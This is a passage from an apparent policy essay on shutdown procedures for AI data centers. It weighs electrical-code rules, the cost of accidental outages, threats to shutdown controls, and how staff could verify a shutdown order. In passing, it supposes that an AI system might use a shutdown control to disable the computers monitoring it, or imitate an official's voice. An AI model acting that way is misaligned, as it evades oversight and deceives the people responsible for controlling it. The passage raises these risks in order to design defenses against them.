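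A 2011 change to the electrical code addresses part of this objection. It lets owners agree with the local authority on a safer place for the button, or do without one if they meet stricter conditions. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* gives the reduced risk of "accidental or malicious power interruption" as a reason for the change. An AI shutdown doesn't need a single button either. The procedure could instead send ten people to 100 pods, which would be very hard to do by accident.

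The cost of a mistake is also manageable. At the revenue estimate used earlier for AI data centers, a 300 MW site earns roughly $330,000 to $420,000 an hour, so an accidental shutdown that took two days to recover from would cost about $16 million to $20 million. If the new procedure caused one such accident in a hundred years, the expected cost would be at most about $200,000 a year. This estimate leaves out harm to customers, which could be much larger at a site that serves hospitals or banks. That risk is another reason to put such customers on separate circuits.

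Security is the harder objection. Hackers could use a shutdown control to extort a company, and a foreign government could use it to disable a country's AI during a conflict. An AI system might use it to shut down the computers monitoring it. A register of backup power would also help these attackers by showing them which sites were most fragile.

Most of this risk comes from controls that work over a network. Switches that work only by hand, in locked rooms, are much harder to misuse from a distance. Tarleton State University's *PE-10*, a policy based on a US government security standard, calls for emergency shutoffs that authorized staff can easily reach and nobody else can activate. Officials could keep the register offline and give each utility and fire service only the entries for its own area.

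Staff would still need to verify an order, since an AI system can imitate an official's voice. They could call back on a number already in the plan and ask a second official to confirm. This might add five or ten minutes, during which a dangerous system would keep running, and would stay online unless the operator had already cut its network connection. Staff should be free to disconnect the network on the first call, because they can reconnect it in minutes if the order is false.
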